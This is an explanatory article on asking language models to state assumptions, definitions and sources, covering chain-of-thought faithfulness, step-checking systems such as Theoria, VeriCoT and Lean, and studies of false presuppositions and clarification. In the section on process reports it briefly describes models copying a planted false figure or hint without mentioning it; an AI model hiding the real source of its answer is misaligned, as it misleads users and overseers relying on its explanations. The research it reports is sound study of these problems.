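# Asking language models for their assumptions, definitions and sources, and why some answers cannot be checked step by step

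## What a request for assumptions, definitions and sources asks of a model

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it on a very large amount of text, then train it further so that its continuations work as answers to questions. ChatGPT and Claude are two such products. Someone who doubts an answer can ask the model to state its assumptions, define its terms, identify which claims need outside evidence, and give the steps that lead to the conclusion. The reply often reads like a careful colleague's explanation.

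People use such replies for two purposes that are easy to confuse. An engineer auditing a model wants to know how it reached an answer, while a tenant who asked it about rent mostly wants to know whether the answer is right. Because of how models write, a self-explanation (text in which a model gives reasons for an answer or describes how it reached it) may help one of them but not the other.

### How a language model produces text

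A language model writes in tokens, each of which is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Given the text so far, the model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again. After "The capital of France is", the token "Paris" gets a high probability and almost every other token gets a very low one. The model writes a long essay the same way, with one run per token.

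In each run, the text passes through a fixed stack of layers as long lists of numbers, and some reasoning happens there without being written out. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) surveys the research on this. For example, when a model is asked which country the author of a certain novel comes from, early layers can identify the author and later layers can use that result to find the country, which is all the reader sees.

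A fixed number of layers also limits how many steps a model can carry out in a single run. Writing out intermediate steps gets around this limit, because each new token brings another run, and later runs can use what earlier ones wrote. The amount of step-by-step computation therefore grows with the length of the text. According to Pan and colleagues, the gains from writing out steps are large in mathematics and symbolic logic and much smaller, sometimes negative, elsewhere. They also describe an experiment in which researchers replaced the meaningful steps with rows of dots, and the models could still solve complex problems. The additional runs helped even though the dots meant nothing to a reader, so a written step can help the model for reasons that have little to do with what it means to a person.

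### Chains of thought, summaries and later explanations

A model's chain of thought is the text it writes before its final answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, by Barez, Wu and colleagues, gives the example of a model asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. The model typically writes that it needs the third side, applies the Pythagorean theorem to get 25 + 144 = 169, takes the square root to get 13, and adds the three sides to get 30 cm. Developers now train "reasoning models" to write long chains of thought before they answer, but as *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) points out, these models still predict one token after another.

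Users of commercial products seldom see a model's raw chain of thought. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, states in its developer documentation, *Thinking*, that no display setting returns it. Developers can get a summary written by a different model, but on recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 the summary is hidden unless they ask for it. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, describes a similar arrangement in *Reasoning models*, written for the GPT-5.5 generation, in which it withholds the raw reasoning and supplies a summary on request. Its open-weight gpt-oss models, which anyone can download and run, are an exception, and OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains to developers how to deal with the raw text.

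A readable summary can still give a reader very little. In OpenAI's own sample, about the capital of France, the summary is a paragraph long and includes remarks on keeping the reply brief and perhaps adding a hint of the city's charm. The answer is one sentence, and the only reason the summary gives for it is that the fact is well known.

When a user reads an answer and asks "how did you get that?", the model runs again, token by token, on a text that now includes its answer and the question, as Sarkar (2024) describes in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*. Sarkar argues that the model cannot report on the calculation behind the answer because it has no information about that calculation, such as which internal values mattered. Asking for the answer and explanation in one prompt may well improve the answer, but the explanation is still ordinary output, produced without special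 access to the process.

The model does have the conversation, but products differ in how much of it they keep. In OpenAI's example of a multi-step conversation, the questions and answers carry over from one turn to the next, but the reasoning text does not. A model asked a turn later to explain itself would then be working from its answer alone, much as an outsider would. Anthropic keeps earlier reasoning in context by default on its recent models, so a later explanation can draw on that reasoning, though not on the layers' calculations, which were never text.

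Sarkar's argument about access holds, but experiments are needed to find out how often an explanation matches the real process anyway.

### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation "plausible" if it convinces people and "faithful" if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. An explanation can have either quality without the other. Their example is a system that learns to write explanations by imitating human ones. It will become good at writing convincing explanations, but nothing in its training ties them to what the model did.

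They also describe an imaginary system that shades the words of a text to show which ones mattered to the model. The system shades random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People find shaded content words more convincing than shaded punctuation, so they trust the correct answers more and make better decisions with the system than without it. Yet the shading is random and doesn't show which words mattered to the model. A tool can therefore help its users even if all its explanations are unfaithful, so better decisions are not evidence of faithfulness.

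A reader also cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by reading it closely. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that if people understood the model well enough to recognise a faithful explanation, they would not need the explanation. Human evaluators measure plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation seems. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about cases such as a courtroom judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing but unfaithful explanation. They also doubt that a perfectly faithful explanation will ever exist, since any explanation simplifies, and they recommend asking how faithful an explanation is and for which inputs.

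Barez and colleagues use "faithful" more strictly, for a chain of thought that both reflects the model's decision process and is correct reasoning. That definition suits their concern with whether professionals can rely on these texts in medicine or law. Jacovi and Goldberg's narrower sense works better for a reader who wants to know what an explanation is good for, because a model can accurately describe a bad reason.

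### How the answer came about, and whether to accept it

A process report is a statement about how the model reached its answer. A supporting argument consists of premises and steps given as reasons for the answer, and a reader can judge it regardless of how the model produced it. One paragraph of a reply often contains both.

Suppose this exact triangle problem appeared many times in the model's training data, and the model simply reproduced the 30, then wrote out the Pythagorean steps under the words "this is how I worked it out". The process report would be false, but the argument would still be correct, and anyone could check it by hand.

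Barez and colleagues imagine a prompt containing a false line that gives the sum of the sides as 32 cm. The model copies the sum without mentioning the line, so the reader gets a wrong sum and no sign of where it came from. Researchers have also found this kind of omission in experiments with planted hints. If the model had added "I took 32 from the line in your question", it would have reported its source accurately, but its argument would still fail because the sum is false.

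Sarkar thinks that for most everyday purposes, a user should care more about the answer than about the process that produced it. Someone who asks an AI system for a spreadsheet formula needs to know what the formula does, and an account of the model's internals would only get in the way. People's own explanations seldom mention neurons either, and they work well enough. Sarkar would keep model-written explanations as prompts for the user's critical thinking, with a notice that they do not describe how the model works.

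*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* holds that a model's justification is correct when it fits the structure of the subject, and rejects the idea that explaining means tracing a mechanism. On this account, a model can produce correct justifications where its training has been consistent with the subject. Users cannot inspect that training, so they have to check the justification against the subject itself.

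*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026), an opinion paper without experiments, recommends treating self-explanations as arguments for people to evaluate, valuable because they make assumptions and alternatives visible. It also states that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon", which is in tension with that recommendation. The statement is too strong for the triangle example, since a reader who has confirmed each step can use the result regardless of how the model produced it. It is much more reasonable when the reader must rely on the model for a premise they cannot confirm, or when the question is about the model's process, as when an applicant wants to know whether a model counted her nationality against her.

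### An invented example: is the rent affordable?

Suppose someone asks whether a rent of 1,600 a month is affordable on a salary of 60,000 a year. The rent comes to 19,200 a year, which is 32% of the salary. That is 100 a month too much under a rule that rent should take no more than 30% of income, but affordable under a 35% rule, with 150 a month to spare. If the tenant lives with a second earner on 40,000, household income is 100,000, the share falls to 19.2%, and the rent is affordable under both rules.

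The arithmetic is trivial, and it hardly bears on the disagreement. A bare "no" from a model could rest on the 30% rule, on the assumption of a single income, or on take-home pay (on 45,000 after tax the share would be about 43%). A user who wants to see which could write:

> Is a rent of 1,600 a month affordable on a salary of 60,000 a year? Give a short answer. Then define the terms it depends on, and say whether another common definition would change the answer. List what you have assumed about my situation. Mark every claim that needs an outside source. Show the calculation with one step per line.

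The prompt above leaves out "show me your thinking". Anthropic has a refusal category for requests to reproduce a model's internal reasoning in the reply, and several current Claude models may refuse such requests. The prompt asks for an argument, which a model can write from scratch. A reply might contain the following items, which are also invented.

| Item in the reply | What would settle it |
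|---|---|
| "Affordable" means that rent takes at most 30% of income before tax. | A choice by the user |
| Yours is the only income in the household. | A fact about the user's case |
| Landlords commonly apply a 30% limit. | A source |
| 1,600 × 12 = 19,200, and 19,200 ÷ 60,000 = 32%. | A recalculation |
| Going slightly over the limit is unwise for someone with few savings. | A judgement |
| I first considered income, then compared it with the rent. | Nothing in the reply |

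Sorting the items tells the user where to spend effort. Only the user knows whether there is a second income, which would reverse the answer. She can check the percentages with a calculator, and in a longer reply she could recalculate a few steps picked at random. The 30% limit needs more care because it serves both as a claim about what landlords use and as a definition of what the tenant can afford. A survey of landlords could confirm the claim, but no survey could show that this tenant ought to mean 30% when she asks what she can afford. The phrase "the standard limit is 30%" obscures this difference. Ordinary words can also depend on unstated definitions. If "rent" includes 160 a month for heating, the share rises to 35.2% and fails the looser rule too. Evidence can help the user judge the last piece of advice, for instance by showing how often tenants with little savings fall behind,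 but two sensible people could read the same figures and disagree about how much risk is too much.

"I first considered income" is a claim about the order of the model's computation, which makes it different from an assumption, a definition or a source. The user did not choose it and cannot look it up, and the calculation gives the same result whether the claim is true or false. Even if a raw chain of thought were available and mentioned income first, it would establish only the order of the written words. The computation may not have had a single order, since Pan and colleagues report evidence that models pursue several routes to an answer in parallel and that the written chain captures only part of them. Testing the claim would require experiments that alter the model's inputs or examine its internal values.

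Many sentences in such replies look like reports of how the model reached its answer, but are useful even if the model didn't reach it that way. For example, the tenant can read "I assumed that you live alone" as a condition, that the answer holds if there is no second income, and check it against her own household. As a report of what the model did, the sentence is as hard to confirm as "I first considered income". The sentence about income doesn't state a condition, so she can ignore it without losing any part of the case for or against the flat.

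## Assumptions: rewriting a solution so that hidden premises show

In the rent example, the model listed the single income as an assumption. If it had left that out, the calculation would still have come to 32%, and nothing in the reply would have pointed to the gap. A hidden premise is a claim that a step needs but the text never states. It can stay unstated even when the model is asked for its assumptions, unless someone compares the list with what the steps require.

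*Theoria* (Saldivar and Slivinski, 2026) describes a system that makes this comparison. It rewrites an answer so that every new claim must come with a stated reason, then has language models judge the reasons one at a time. The paper is a preprint by two independent researchers, and its samples are small.

### How Theoria rewrites a solution

A model called the solver answers the question in ordinary prose, using web search if needed. Another model then rewrites the prose as a series of states, each a list of short statements. The top line of a state holds what the problem asks for, which starts as "ANSWER = ?", and the other lines hold what the solution has established so far.

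Each move from one state to the next carries a label for the kind of reason behind it:

- A citation appeals to a theorem, a definition or a law.
- A computation covers arithmetic, algebra and other mechanical operations. It can turn 2x + 3 = 7 into x = 2, but it cannot divide by a quantity that might be zero.
- A problem-given step copies a fact that the problem states outright. If the fact merely follows from the problem, the step needs a citation or a computation instead.

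A step passes if it meets this condition:

> Δ(Sᵢ₋₁, Sᵢ) ⊆ L(τᵢ, eᵢ; Sᵢ₋₁, P)

Here P is the problem, Sᵢ₋₁ is the state before the step and Sᵢ is the state after it. Δ is everything that changed between the two states. The evidence given for the step is eᵢ, its label is τᵢ, and L is the set of changes that this evidence justifies. The symbol ⊆ means that everything on the left must also be on the right, so the evidence has to justify the whole change. Anything the evidence depends on must already be in the earlier state. A step can therefore fail even though its conclusion is true.

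Saldivar and Slivinski's example is a proof that goes straight from "let p be an odd prime" to a property of the Legendre symbol. For a whole number a, this symbol is 0 if p divides a. Otherwise, it is 1 if a leaves the same remainder as some square when divided by p, and −1 if not. With p = 7, the symbol is 1 for a = 2 (because 9 is a square and also leaves remainder 2), −1 for a = 3 and 0 for a = 14.

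They leave the property open, so suppose the proof claims that the symbol is 1 or −1. In prose the sentence reads smoothly, and for most numbers it is true. It fails for 14, because it needs the premise that p does not divide a. In Theoria's format the same move would look like this:

| State | Lines | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ANSWER = ?; p is an odd prime; a is a whole number | Copied from the problem |
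| 1 | As before, plus: the symbol of a is 1 or −1 | Citation: definition of the Legendre symbol |

The model that judges citations now has to decide whether the definition justifies the new line, given only what is in state 0. It does not, so the rewriting model has to repair the proof by adding "p does not divide a" as a separate step. If the problem gives that fact, the step is easy to label. Otherwise, the solution must also handle the value 0. Saldivar and Slivinski note that the prose version can also assume a convention about remainders (on division by 7, some authors write 5 where others write −2) and use a theorem whose conditions the proof has only partly met.

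They argue that a hidden premise cannot stay hidden in this format. Either it turns up as a new line that no evidence supports, or it is missing and the state is incomplete. But a judge still has to notice what is missing. In the table above, "p does not divide a" appears nowhere, and the judge will object only if it knows the definition well. Saldivar and Slivinski allow for this by splitting the chance of missing an error into two parts:

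> P(miss) = P(not exposed) + P(exposed) × P(judge misses it, given that it is exposed)

They designed the rewriting to reduce the first part. The second depends on the judges, which are language models instructed to look for mistakes. No separate program works out what changed between two states, so the judges have to find the differences by reading.

Strict judges also object to things that any mathematician would let pass. A filter overrides an objection if every point in it is a quibble. Theoria can accept a step that relies on a standard convention, provided the convention has a published source and fully resolves the objection. It then records the convention as an assumption, so a reader can see it and disagree. If a solution still fails after a limited number of repairs, Theoria does not certify the answer.

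### Ninety-five proofs with a planted error

To test the format, Saldivar and Slivinski generated 95 faulty proofs by machine, each with one planted error, in 15 fields including algebra, biology and economics. GPT-5.5 with web search judged every proof both one step at a time, given the states before and after the step, and as a whole, reading the full proof in one go.

| Planted error | Proofs | Caught step by step | Caught by the whole-proof judge |
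|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden premise | 32 | 29 | 20 |
| Invented citation | 20 | 20 | 18 |
| Arithmetic error | 20 | 19 | 19 |
| Misapplied theorem | 14 | 13 | 13 |
| Circular reasoning | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| All | 95 | 90 (94.7%) | 79 (83.2%) |

Hidden premises account for nine of the eleven extra catches. Saldivar and Slivinski had predicted an advantage for hidden premises and invented citations, but not for arithmetic errors. A wrong number is visible in either format, but a reader of ordinary prose can easily miss that a condition is missing. The overall difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0017).

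The cause of the gain is harder to establish. The step-by-step condition also used specialised judges and many separate calls to the model, which may explain some of the gain. The equal arithmetic scores are weak evidence against that explanation, because both methods caught 19 of 20 and neither could have scored much higher.

False alarms matter too, because a judge that rejected every proof would have caught all 95 errors. The test included 15 correct proofs, but Saldivar and Slivinski don't report results for them. In a smaller test with 24 handmade faulty proofs and six correct ones, neither method ended up rejecting a correct proof.

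Planted errors may also be unusually easy to find. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o classified 75% of steps correctly in school mathematics solutions with planted errors, but only 54% in solutions where a model had made the errors by itself. This does not invalidate the comparison between the two judging methods, but 94.7% is probably too high an estimate for ordinary mistakes.

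### The 185 expert problems

Saldivar and Slivinski also ran the full system on 200 text-only questions from a cleaned version of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level problems. Fifteen runs crashed or hit a content filter. On the remaining 185, the solver alone was right 155 times (83.8%). Theoria certified 105 answers, and 96 of those (91.4%) matched the answer key. On the 80 problems where it did not certify an answer, the solver was right 58 times by one of the paper's counts, so the lack of certification is only weak evidence that an answer is wrong.

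Whole-proof judges did just as well. Two models gave every answer a confidence score, and Saldivar and Slivinski took the top 105 from each. Of those, 97 and 98 matched the answer key, and Saldivar and Slivinski say that precision alone does not justify their system. They also told one of the judges, Claude Opus, to accept only answers it was highly confident in. It accepted 148, of which 134 were right. That is 38 more correct answers and five more wrong ones than Theoria accepted, a trade-off many users would accept.

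Using both methods gives a stricter filter. Theoria and Opus both accepted 77 answers, and 74 of them were right.

All of these figures count answers that match a key, and an answer can match even when the argument for it is unsound. *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Ling, Fang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which ChatGPT was asked how much more likely it is to roll a number above 3 on a six-sided die than to roll two even numbers in a row. The correct probabilities are 1/2 and 1/4, a difference of 1/4. ChatGPT got 1/3 and 1/12, which also differ by 1/4, so a score based on final answers would count its solution as a success.

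Unlike a confidence score, Theoria provides a list of steps that a person can dispute one by one. This is the strongest reason to use it, although Saldivar and Slivinski did not test whether the list helps people find more errors.

### Nine disputed answers

Nine certified answers did not match the answer key. Saldivar and Slivinski had a panel of four models vote on them twice, once with the answers unlabelled and once with labels showing which was Theoria's. A verdict required at least three matching votes. The panel chose Theoria's answer on two problems and the key's on one, and Saldivar and Slivinski class the other six as ambiguous.

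"Ambiguous" covers several voting patterns here. On one problem, all four models judged in both rounds that neither answer was clearly better. On another, no model voted that way, but the panel split two against two both times. On a third, the unlabelled vote favoured Theoria by three to none, but the later labelled vote favoured the key by two to one. Some of the six problems may have two reasonable readings, and others may be hard for the panel.

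If a question really has two readings, the answer depends on an assumption that the question leaves open, as the rent answer depended on the second income. It is then useful to report the assumption and the answer that follows from each reading. Experts wrote and reviewed the questions, so it is plausible that the rewriting exposed ambiguities they had missed. But the evidence for this comes from GPT and Claude models, the same two families that graded the answers.

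The paper also gives a more generous score, which counts all 105 certified answers as correct or at least defensible. But on one problem, its own panel sided with the answer key over the certified answer. By the panel's votes, between 98 and 104 of the answers are correct. Another reason for caution is that the paper's comparison of errors across methods lists eight mistakes by Theoria, only six of which are among the nine disputed answers.

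### When the first state is wrong

The condition on changes applies from state 0 onwards, so it cannot help if state 0 misstates the problem. Saldivar and Slivinski give the example of a system that reads "at most" as "at least". One of the judges compares state 0 with the problem text but can miss a subtle misreading, and every later step may then be licensed. A word whose meaning changes gradually between steps can go unnoticed in a similar way.

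Ling and colleagues had met this problem three years earlier. In one of their questions, Melanie has 10 quarters and 17 pennies, her father gives her 27 pennies and her mother gives her 19, and the model must work out how many pennies she has now. The expected answer is 17 + 27 + 19 = 63. ChatGPT took "pennies" as a unit of money and converted the quarters, so it started from 250 + 17 = 267. Each step followed from that reading, and their step-by-step check found no error.

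Some subjects also fit the format badly. On 65 graduate-level science questions, Theoria certified 34 answers, and 33 of them were right. Of the 31 answers it declined to certify, 26 were also right. It certified all seven answers in general physics but only 7 of 22 in organic chemistry, where reasoning about how to make a compound was hard to express as licensed steps. Saldivar and Slivinski suggest that experimental science would need more labels, such as ones for measurements and statistical inferences.

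### Linking each step to what it uses

Ling and colleagues' method is the forerunner of systems like Theoria. The model numbers the facts in the question, then writes each step with the numbers of the statements it relies on. A model checks each step by looking only at that step and the statements it cites.

In one of their examples, the question states that March had 0.81 inches of rain and that April had 0.35 inches less. ChatGPT correctly calculated 0.81 − 0.35 = 0.46, but listed only the statement about the difference as a premise. The check rejected the step because the March figure was missing. This is strict, since the figure was in the question, but it shows how a check can find a missing premise in a solution with the right answer.

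With GPT-3.5, this method correctly sorted 69% of solutions into sound and faulty, compared with 52% when the model read a whole solution at once. The whole-solution check was close to useless because it accepted nearly everything and caught only 7% of the faulty solutions. Step-by-step checking caught 54%, but it accepted fewer of the sound solutions (85%, compared with 97%). GPT-3.5 is long out of date, so the direction of these results is more informative than the exact numbers.

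Ling and colleagues need the solver to write in their numbered format, whereas Mukherjee and colleagues take an ordinary solution and have a model link each step to its premises afterwards. For each step, the model picks out all the earlier steps needed to verify it, and no others. A model then checks the step's arithmetic without reference to other steps, and its logic using only those premises. A program then follows the links to find "accumulation errors", steps that are valid in themselves but rest on an earlier mistake.

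This helped most with accumulation errors. In wrong solutions to school problems, Llama 3.1 70B identified 12% of them when it saw the full solution and 58% with the links. For steps that contained a mistake of their own, the figure rose from 61% to 75%. But the model recognised fewer of the correct steps, 89% instead of 97%. A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, did worse overall on competition problems with the links because it began to reject many correct steps. OpenAI's o1-preview supplied the reference labels. The researchers checked 71 of them by hand and disagreed with five of the error labels and four of the premise labels.

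The links can only lead to written steps. If a solution never states that p does not divide a, a checker may notice that the linked premises are too weak, but the method cannot supply the missing premise.

### Generating the missing premise

*VERICOT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that supplies premises that a solution leaves unstated. A language model translates each step of the solution into a logical formula. A solver, a program that applies fixed logical rules, then tests whether the formula follows from what is already established or contradicts it. If the formula neither follows nor contradicts, a language model proposes premises from the source text or from common sense, and the solver tests whether the step follows with those premises added.

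VeriCoT's worked example is about a boy called Charlie, who was born in 2005 and lives with his father. Under the example's rules, a child qualifies for benefits if they are under 21 and live with a parent. A solution states that Charlie is at most 18 in 2023 and therefore qualifies. This is obvious to a person, but nothing in the logic connects a birth year with an age. VeriCoT's model adds the premise that someone's age is at most the current year minus their birth year, and the step then follows.

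Feng and colleagues write that if the solution had said Charlie was "at most 15", the solver would report a contradiction. This is a mistake, since someone who is at most 18 may also be at most 15. The solver would instead find the step unsupported, which their scheme treats as a different failure. The distinction is useful to a reader because an unsupported step may only need another premise, while a contradiction means that something already written must be removed.

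The researchers tested VeriCoT on solutions by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It passed 45% of the solutions to logic puzzles, 25% to biomedical questions and 15% to tax-law questions. Among the puzzle solutions that passed, 94% had the right answer, compared with 76% of all puzzle solutions. The gain was smaller for tax law (87% compared with 80%) and smallest for biomedical questions (84% compared with 81%). Very little of the reasoning was complete as written, since the pass rate fell from 45% to 3% for puzzles and to below 1% for tax law when the researchers switched off premise generation.

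A generated premise may be false, so VeriCoT can have another model judge the premises. That model accepted between 84% and 93% of the common-sense premises, depending on the subject, but rated only about four in five of them as necessary for the step. Feng and colleagues note that the solver proves a relation between formulas, but doesn't guarantee that the premises are true or that the translation from ordinary language is correct.

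A gap also usually has more than one premise that would fill it. Feng and Hunter (2026), in *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes*, study everyday arguments that leave something out, such as "the weather report predicts rain, so you should take an umbrella". The simplest premise to add is that you should take an umbrella when the report predicts rain. The premises that you dislike getting wet and that an umbrella prevents it would fill the gap equally well.

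In tests, a language model wrote up to three connecting premises for each argument, and a program checked whether the conclusion then followed. In one set of arguments whose conclusions should follow, 28% passed with no added premise, 29% with the single premise supplied in the dataset, and 56% with three generated premises. The generated premises fitted the program's logic much better than the dataset's own, which is a reason to doubt that passing the check shows what the writer had in mind.

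*Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs* (Feng and Hunter, 2026) describes a later experiment in which a model was told whether a statement was supposed to support or contradict a claim, then wrote premises to connect the two. Accuracy at recovering the relation rose from 0.426 to 0.555 with four premises, where random guessing would give 0.333. One of the arguments is that landfills are a bad way to handle rubbish because they smell. A single added premise, that odour is a negative environmental impact, is enough to make sense of it. The longer version adds premises about poor decomposition, harmful gases, air pollution and damage to health. Each of these is a new factual claim that needs evidence, and the person who complained about the smell may have believed none of them.

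A user can test a premise that a model supplies, such as "I assumed that you live alone" in the rent example, without knowing whether the model relied on it. She can also refuse to supply missing premises herself. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a contest in which models criticise one another's answers. A critic can win by showing that an answer, even one that might be correct, omits an assumption or step needed to check it in reasonable time. Whoever gave the answer is therefore responsible for making it checkable. This rule is sensible for ordinary users too, because a sympathetic reader tends to supply missing premises without noticing.

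### Formal proof in Lean

Theoria and the linking methods depend on a model to decide whether a reason is good enough, and VeriCoT depends on one to translate. Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check, does not use a model to check steps. An author writes a statement and a proof in Lean, and a small program called the kernel tests every step against fixed rules. If a proof depends on p not dividing a, the kernel will not accept it until the author proves that fact or lists it as a condition of the theorem. Saldivar and Slivinski concede that where a problem has an unambiguous formal version and someone can find a proof, this kind of checking gives better assurance than their own system.

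However, the kernel checks only the formal statement, not whether it matches the original question. For example, anyone can write a correct proof in Lean that 10 × 25 + 17 + 27 + 19 = 313, and the kernel will accept it, even though the answer to the question about Melanie's pennies is 63.

Other mismatches are harder to see. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so a subtraction that would go below zero gives zero, and "3 − 5 = 0" is a theorem. A statement about the difference between two natural numbers can therefore look exactly as it would in a textbook but mean something else. Conditions can also cause problems. Adding "p does not divide a" to a theorem makes the premise explicit, but if the original question covered every whole number, the theorem now answers a narrower one. If a theorem's conditions contradict each other, any conclusion follows from them.

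Marro and colleagues argue that formal tools still require people who understand what the tools do and can tell whether the input is well specified. The formal statement is usually much shorter than the proof. A mathematician who trusts the kernel can skip the proof and compare the statement, and every definition it uses, with the original question.

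## Definitions: questions that rest on a false assumption or an unclear term

A mathematician can compare a formal statement with the original question only if the question has one clear meaning, and many questions don't have one. In *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026) used a model to classify the questions in several common test sets. The model judged that between 16% and more than 50% of the questions, depending on the set, lacked context needed to interpret them. When the researchers added the missing context and kept the expected answers the same, models answered more of these questions correctly. Some of Theoria's disputed answers may have come from questions like these.

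Three faults are common in questions, and each needs a different reply. The first is a false presupposition, which means the question takes something untrue for granted. Someone once typed "Where was the Titanic built Southampton" into a search engine. The ship sailed from Southampton but was built in Belfast, so a good reply corrects the assumption and gives the right city.

A term can also have several meanings. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) gives the example "What is the flower of the dead in Spanish?", which could be a request for a translation or for the name of the flower that Mexicans use on the Day of the Dead. Both answers are short, so a good reply gives "flor de los muertos" for the first meaning and "cempasúchil", a marigold, for the second.

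Finally, a question can leave out a condition. "Who was the president?" doesn't specify a country or a year, and there are too many combinations to cover, so a good reply is to ask for both. Outside evidence can show that a presupposition is false, but only the user knows which meaning or year she meant.

### Checking what a question takes for granted

Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, compared several ways of catching false presuppositions. One of them has four stages. Their test questions include "Which year did Anne Frank give birth to Johann Wolfgang von Goethe?", for which the stages might go as follows (the intermediate text is invented):

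1. A model turns the question into a statement: "Anne Frank gave birth to Johann Wolfgang von Goethe in a certain year."
2. A model lists the assumptions in the statement, such as "Anne Frank had a child" and "Anne Frank was Goethe's mother".
3. A model labels each assumption true or false, with the help of retrieved passages or, if there are none, a passage that a model writes. Goethe's birth came 180 years before Anne Frank's, so the second assumption is false.
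4. If any assumption is false, the model corrects it in the reply. Otherwise, it answers the question normally.

Wang and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Flash and four small open-weight models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and OLMo families. They used four datasets: real search queries, questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, pairs built automatically from a database of facts, and questions about cancer that a model wrote and physicians verified. Each dataset mixes questions that have false presuppositions with ordinary ones.

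Gemini 3 Flash also graded the replies from 1 to 5. For a question with a false presupposition, a 5 required a clear correction and a good explanation. For an ordinary question, a 5 meant that the reply answered it without challenging it.

To estimate how the methods would do in normal use, the researchers read 100 questions from real ChatGPT conversations and found false presuppositions in about 13. They then weighted the two average grades accordingly:

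> overall score = 0.13 × (average grade on false-presupposition questions) + 0.87 × (average grade on ordinary questions)

The table shows Gemini 3 Flash's results on the cancer questions when it had no retrieved passages. The values in the last column come from applying the formula to the published grades.

| Method | Grade 5 on false-presupposition questions | Grade 5 on ordinary questions | Overall score |
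|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 29% | 100% | 4.63 |
| Answer with a prompt tuned on both kinds of question | 50% | 96% | 4.65 |
| Four-stage procedure | 84% | 53% | 3.59 |
| First ask whether the question has any false assumption | 92% | 5% | 1.66 |

The four-stage procedure corrects far more false presuppositions than direct answering, but it also challenges many questions that don't have one. On these figures, it would do better overall than direct answering only if more than about 41% of questions had a false presupposition. Although the sample of 100 questions is small and Wang and colleagues expect higher rates in medicine and law, the 13% found in the sample is far below that threshold.

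They conclude that direct answering is best overall. But in this table, the prompt tuned on both kinds of question does equally well and corrects many more false presuppositions, so some improvement seems possible with little loss. The grading also favours direct answers, because a reply to an ordinary question can get a 5 even if the answer is wrong. The formula gives equal weight to needless corrections and missed false presuppositions, though a patient might well prefer a few needless corrections to one missed myth about cancer treatment.

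### Why weak checking spoils ordinary answers

To find the weak stage, Wang and colleagues gave the checkers assumptions already known to be true or false. On the cancer questions, Gemini rejected 93 of 100 false assumptions but accepted only 38 of 116 true ones. It accepted 36 of the true ones with web search, and 25 when it reasoned before answering but had no search. OLMo 3 rejected all 100 false assumptions, but also 96 of the 116 true ones.

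Gemini did better on the questions built from a database, where it accepted 74% of true assumptions. That rate is still low for questions with several assumptions. If errors are independent, Gemini would accept three out of three true assumptions only about 40% of the time, and a single wrong rejection is enough to make the reply "correct" a true assumption.

According to Wang and colleagues, the checkers reject what they cannot confirm. The prompt contributes to this by allowing only the words "true" and "false". VeriCoT's solver at least separates claims that contradict the evidence from claims that the evidence does not settle. This distinction matters when a question begins with a nephew's cancer diagnosis, which no retrieved passage could confirm. A checker with a third label for unsettled claims could avoid rejecting such an assumption, and the reply could state it as a condition.

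A user who asks a model to list the assumptions in a question can find the list useful and still distrust the model's judgments about whether each one is true. Whether a question assumes something false is a factual matter, so a model's claim that it does needs evidence as much as its answer does.

### How often models ask

Su and Cardie gave ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1,000 questions that people had already sorted into ambiguous and clear. Most models identified more than half of the ambiguous questions when asked whether they were ambiguous, but no model requested clarification on more than about 5% of them when asked only to answer. Su and Cardie describe this as knowing without showing. However, many of the models also called a large share of the clear questions ambiguous, which weakens the evidence that they could recognise ambiguity.

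Newer models ask for clarification more often, at least when a question is plainly incomplete. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) gave five open-weight models 142 factual questions with and without their subject. A question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) removed the scope, the technical terms and the user's stated preferences from questions given to research agents, which are models that search the web and write long reports with citations.

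| Test | Asked | Stated an assumption and answered | Answered with neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadi and colleagues, five models | 33.7% (includes refusals) | 3.8% | 62.5% |
| Wen and colleagues, GPT-5.4 with search tools | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% |
| Wen and colleagues, DR Tulu | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% |
| Wen and colleagues, Tongyi DeepResearch | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% |

The agents' figures come from the vaguest questions in one of three test sets. In another set, DR Tulu stated an assumption about half the time, so the rates depend heavily on the questions.

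When models guessed at a missing subject without saying so, they were wrong more often. In the test by Sadi and colleagues, the error rate among answers rose from 39.1% for complete questions to 52.0% when the subject was missing. The wording gave readers little warning, since only 27% of the wrong answers to incomplete questions contained a phrase such as "I think", compared with 22% of the wrong answers to complete ones. The models were told to answer concisely, which may have discouraged them from asking or explaining. The two people who scored the replies had also marked many clarifying questions as wrong answers, a practice that rewards guessing, and the researchers had to relabel 247 replies.

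GPT-5.4's reports covered 61% of what the graders wanted when the questions were complete and 22% when they were vague. In the two test sets where Wen and colleagues measured citations, the cited documents supported the reports' claims about as often for vague questions as for complete ones. A reader who checked only the citations would not notice that a report had answered a different question from the one the user meant.

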